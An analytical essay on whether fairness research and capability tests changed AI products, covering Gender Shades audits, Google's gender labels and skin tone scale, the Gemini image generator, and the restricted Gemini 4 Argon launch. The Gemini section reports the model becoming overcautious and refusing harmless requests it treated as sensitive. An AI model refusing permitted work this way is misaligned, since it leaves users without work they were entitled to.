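*Gender Shades* is the best-documented case of fairness research changing commercial products, because a follow-up study measured its effects. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the services of the three companies that the original study had named. They also tested services from two companies it had not named, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos. Raji later co-wrote the SMACTR paper, but neither audit was Google's work.

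### Face-analysis services before and after an audit

In August 2018, the researchers ran the same portraits of members of parliament through all five services. By then, each of the three named companies had released a new version.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
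| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies reduced errors most for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors in the first audit. Their overall error rates also fell, so they had not achieved this by making the service less accurate for everyone else.

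The way Buolamwini and Gebru released their results may have helped. They followed a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw warns the manufacturer before telling the public. In December 2017 they sent the companies the paper with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names. Each company could then see that its competitors had also done badly, and that whoever fixed the problem first would look better than the rest. IBM had a new version ready 66 days after receiving the paper. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months.

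IBM also published its own error rate for darker-skinned women, about 3.5%, while outside researchers measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. It took an outside test to show how much this choice lowered the reported error rate.

The improvement was also narrow. The US standards agency NIST later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False positive rates were 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM built a more varied collection of faces, Diversity in Faces, using pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people who had posted them.

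A larger change came in June 2020, when IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, in Amazon's case for at least a year. Civil rights groups, shareholders and politicians had been citing *Gender Shades* in letters for some time. But the companies acted during nationwide protests against racism, and there is no good way to tell how much the research contributed. The protests probably put pressure on the companies to act, with the audit as an argument for doing so.

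### Google's gender labels and skin tone scale

Google's Cloud Vision API identifies what is in a picture. In February 2020, Google stopped it from labelling people "man" or "woman" and had it use words such as "person" instead. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that gender can't be inferred from appearance, and cited Google's AI Principle on avoiding unfair bias.

It is less clear whose work persuaded Google. A few months earlier, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder had tested commercial services on more than 2,000 Instagram pictures found through hashtags such as #woman, #transman and #nonbinary. VentureBeat reports that the services mistook trans men for women 38% of the time, although Biometric Update puts the figure at around 30%. The services were always wrong about people who were neither men nor women, because they had labels only for those two genders.

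Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, who led that study, welcomed Google's decision but thought the company was trying to set itself apart from competitors. Google had less to lose than some of them because it had never offered a dedicated gender classifier. The Ethical AI team had published on the problems of assigning people to groups by appearance and may well have influenced the decision, but Google didn't say which employees had argued for it.

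The change put pressure on Microsoft, Amazon and IBM to do the same, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants pressured to follow Google in removing gender labels*, which quotes Buolamwini as saying it sends a message that "design choices can be changed". Removing the gender labels eliminated labeling errors, but customers could no longer use them to check how many women appeared in a photo library.

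Two years later, Google released the Monk Skin Tone scale, which it developed with Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who had studied discrimination by skin tone for more than ten years. The scale has ten shades, compared with six on the Fitzpatrick scale that Buolamwini and Gebru used. In research by Google, Americans, especially those with darker skin, found the new scale more representative of their own skin than the industry's existing standard.

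Google announced that people searching for make-up could filter pictures by skin tone, and that it had used the scale to evaluate new photo filters and test its face detectors. By July 2022 the scale was in Google's image search and photo filters, according to Harvard (2022). The link between research and product is direct here because the search filter sorts pictures by the scale. The scale's effect on accuracy is unknown, since Google's announcement includes no error rates for its face detectors from before or after it used the scale.

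Google released the scale for anyone to use, so it could still be useful outside the company. A developer whose test photographs have no skin-type labels, like those for the smile detector, can now label them with a finer set of categories. Google credited Monk for the scale. Mitchell and Gebru had left the company more than a year before its release.

### The Gemini image generator

In February 2024, Google's attempt to make its Gemini chatbot fairer led to errors in a new feature that created pictures of people. Users found that it tended not to draw white people and that it produced racially diverse Nazis. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people on February 22, about three weeks after the feature launched, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

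The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had adjusted the feature so that a request for, say, football players would produce people of various ethnicities. That is a reasonable response to the stereotypes in earlier image generators such as DALL·E 2. But the adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as historical scenes or a request for a white veterinarian. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

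Some critics blamed the whole field of AI ethics, but Mitchell replied in TIME that Google had misapplied it. In her account, ethics work starts with listing the ways people are likely to use a system and might misuse it, then working out what a good result would be in each case. A request for a picture of a doctor for a brochure needs different treatment from a request for a picture of a German soldier in 1943, but Google seems to have handled both the same way.

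Mitchell thought the developers had got another step largely right, because they had foreseen that the model might show too many white people. She suspected they foresaw this because it would have been an obvious public relations disaster, like the "gorillas" label in Google Photos. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, accused Google of timidity and said technology companies had long been sensitive to accusations of bias. Although Mitchell and Stratechery disagree about a great deal, both describe a company guarding against accusations of bias in particular.

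Google had fired Mitchell, so she isn't a neutral witness, and she is only guessing that the staff who were best at foreseeing uses had too little power. But Raghavan's explanation supports her main point, which doesn't depend on that guess. A tester who asked for a few historical scenes would probably have found the problem in minutes. The mapping and testing stages of SMACTR should produce this sort of test, and anyone filling in the "intended use" section of a model card would have had to write down whether historical pictures were included.

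Fairness concerns therefore changed this product twice. The adjustment was deliberate and badly tested, and the later pause followed ridicule on social media. No audit or model card visibly contributed to the pause.

### Google DeepMind models that set off a warning

Some Gemini models have reached Google DeepMind's alert thresholds for catastrophic risks. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem, had reached the one for weapons. In August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached an alert threshold in both areas. Google did not conclude that any of the three had reached a critical level, and it released them all.

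After the Gemini 2.5 Pro result, Google said it was speeding up its work on safeguards against cyberattacks. Outsiders can't tell how much faster the work went, or whether it would have gone just as fast without that result.

The restrictions on access are easier to see. On September 3, 2026, Google opened the Fairwind Program, which lets vetted organisations that defend computer systems use its models for security work, starting with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. On September 30, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a much more capable model that would be "rolling out soon".

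*Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that, outside Google, only Fairwind members could use Argon at first. By then, more than 650 organisations had joined Fairwind, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing abilities at this level "requires a phased approach", and Google said it was still strengthening safeguards against the model's use in cyberattacks or weapons development.

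Fairwind members and Google's own teams got a version with the cybersecurity restrictions removed. The programme therefore leaves the dangerous ability intact and controls who has it. This makes sense if defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model, but it relies heavily on the vetting and on none of the 650 organisations having a careless or dishonest employee. Thousands of Google employees were also already using Argon for jobs such as rewriting old code in a safer programming language.

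Google published its long safety report on Argon in October, and Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach on October 13 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has a section on the Fairwind Program, so Google counts it as a safeguard as well as a way to win customers. The timing was better than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card came weeks after its launch.

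No capability test is known to have stopped a Google DeepMind release. After these tests, Google has done more work on safeguards and, in Argon's case, launched to a limited group. Google could also have cancelled models, or dropped products early because of a fairness review, without outsiders knowing, since it has no general duty to announce what it decides not to release.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

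Several possible causes were usually present at once.

| Change | Supposed cause | How strong the link is | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three face-analysis services improved, 2018 | *Gender Shades* | Strong | The companies were improving their training data anyway |
| Large companies stopped selling face recognition to police, 2020 | Audits of face analysis | Moderate | Protests against racism |
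| Google removed gender labels, 2020 | Research on misclassified people | Moderate | A wish to stand apart from competitors |
| Google added skin tone filters, 2022 | Monk's research | Strong for the features, unknown for accuracy | Demand from users |
| Gemini stopped drawing people, 2024 | Public ridicule | Strong | None that is convincing |
| Google worked faster on cyber safeguards, 2025 | An alert threshold | Moderate, and based on Google's word | The work was already planned |
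| Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Concern about dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Government pressure and commercial interest |

Rival formats existed in 2018, so developers would probably be attaching some other document to their models, perhaps a version of IBM's FactSheet, if Mitchell and colleagues had never written "Model Cards for Model Reporting." The model card for Jigsaw's toxicity classifier recorded a reduction in bias but did not cause it.

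Companies also have commercial reasons to restrict access to a model. It may be expensive to run, and a limited launch lets the company start with the customers it most wants. Calling a model too powerful for the general public is good publicity. A company can have these reasons and still be restricting access for safety.

Google was also taking part in a voluntary US process that gives officials access to models before release. Ginzburg (2026), in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, notes that Argon's limited launch came two days after President Trump gathered the industry's leaders to sign a joint safety agreement. The agreement may well have made Google reluctant to give everyone a model that is good at finding security flaws.

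### Would it have happened anyway?

Showing that research or a test caused a change requires showing that the change would probably not have happened without it, or would have happened much later. The best evidence would be a comparison with similar companies that faced no audit or test. If those companies made the same change at the same time, the audit or test probably mattered little.

Where there is no good comparison, other evidence can help show whether a finding led to a change. The link is more convincing if the change closely matches the finding, rather than being a general improvement, and if it began soon after the finding and not before. It is also more convincing if the company gave up something valuable, because then its commercial interests don't explain the decision. A company's public explanation is weaker evidence, since companies like to present their decisions as principled,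 but it is stronger when it admits a fault that an outsider found.

The strongest evidence that fairness research changed products is the improvement of the three face-analysis services. The improvements followed *Gender Shades*, although IBM released its new version so quickly that some of the work may already have been under way. They also closely match the paper's finding, because darker-skinned women benefited most. Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, even though this drew attention to an embarrassing result.

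Nobody measured the error rates of Amazon and Kairos in 2017, which limits the comparison with them. They could have improved just as much from a worse start, though this is unlikely for Amazon. Among the companies named in the first audit, IBM improved the least for darker-skinned women, by about 17.7 percentage points. To improve by the same amount, Amazon would have needed to start with an error rate of about 49%, roughly the same as random guessing. To match the 30-point improvement of Face++, it would have needed to start at 62%, which is worse than random guessing. Kairos could have matched IBM by starting at 40%, but that is a higher error rate than any of the three services had in the first audit.

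The companies also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru did not pick their targets at random, and Microsoft may have cared more about the problem than Amazon did. Amazon and Kairos could also read the study once it was public, and Kairos's chief executive responded to it. The comparison therefore tests the effect of naming a company, and it suggests that this effect was large. Without the audit, the three services would probably have improved eventually as training data became more varied, but it is unlikely that all three would have improved so much for the same group within eight months.

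The restricted launch of Argon is the strongest case on the catastrophic-risk side, and it passes some of the same tests. The restriction fits the risk, because the people who got access defend computer systems. It probably also lost Google some sales. Riley reports that Argon came first on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's charts, eight days after Anthropic had released a competing model, and a company in that position would normally want to sell to everyone immediately.

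The joint agreement can't be the whole explanation either, because Google had opened the Fairwind Program almost four weeks before the signing and had already put a less capable security model into it. Companies may have known the agreement was coming and acted early, but the simpler explanation is that Google was worried about what these models could do to computer systems.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind's framework led to the restriction. Google cited the level of the model's abilities and unfinished safeguards. Those reasons are consistent with reviewers having applied the framework, but also with executives becoming nervous about a model that could find security flaws, or with officials asking for more time. There is no comparison that would separate these explanations, because OpenAI and Anthropic have similar frameworks and deal with the same government. The restriction was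 also temporary from the start, so any effect the framework had was to delay the release.

It is fair to conclude that concern about dangerous capabilities changed how Google released Argon, but so far the claim that the framework itself changed the decision rests mostly on Google's own account. The most useful evidence would be a record showing that Google's product staff asked for a wider launch and that the framework's reviewers refused because of a test result, but no such record is public.
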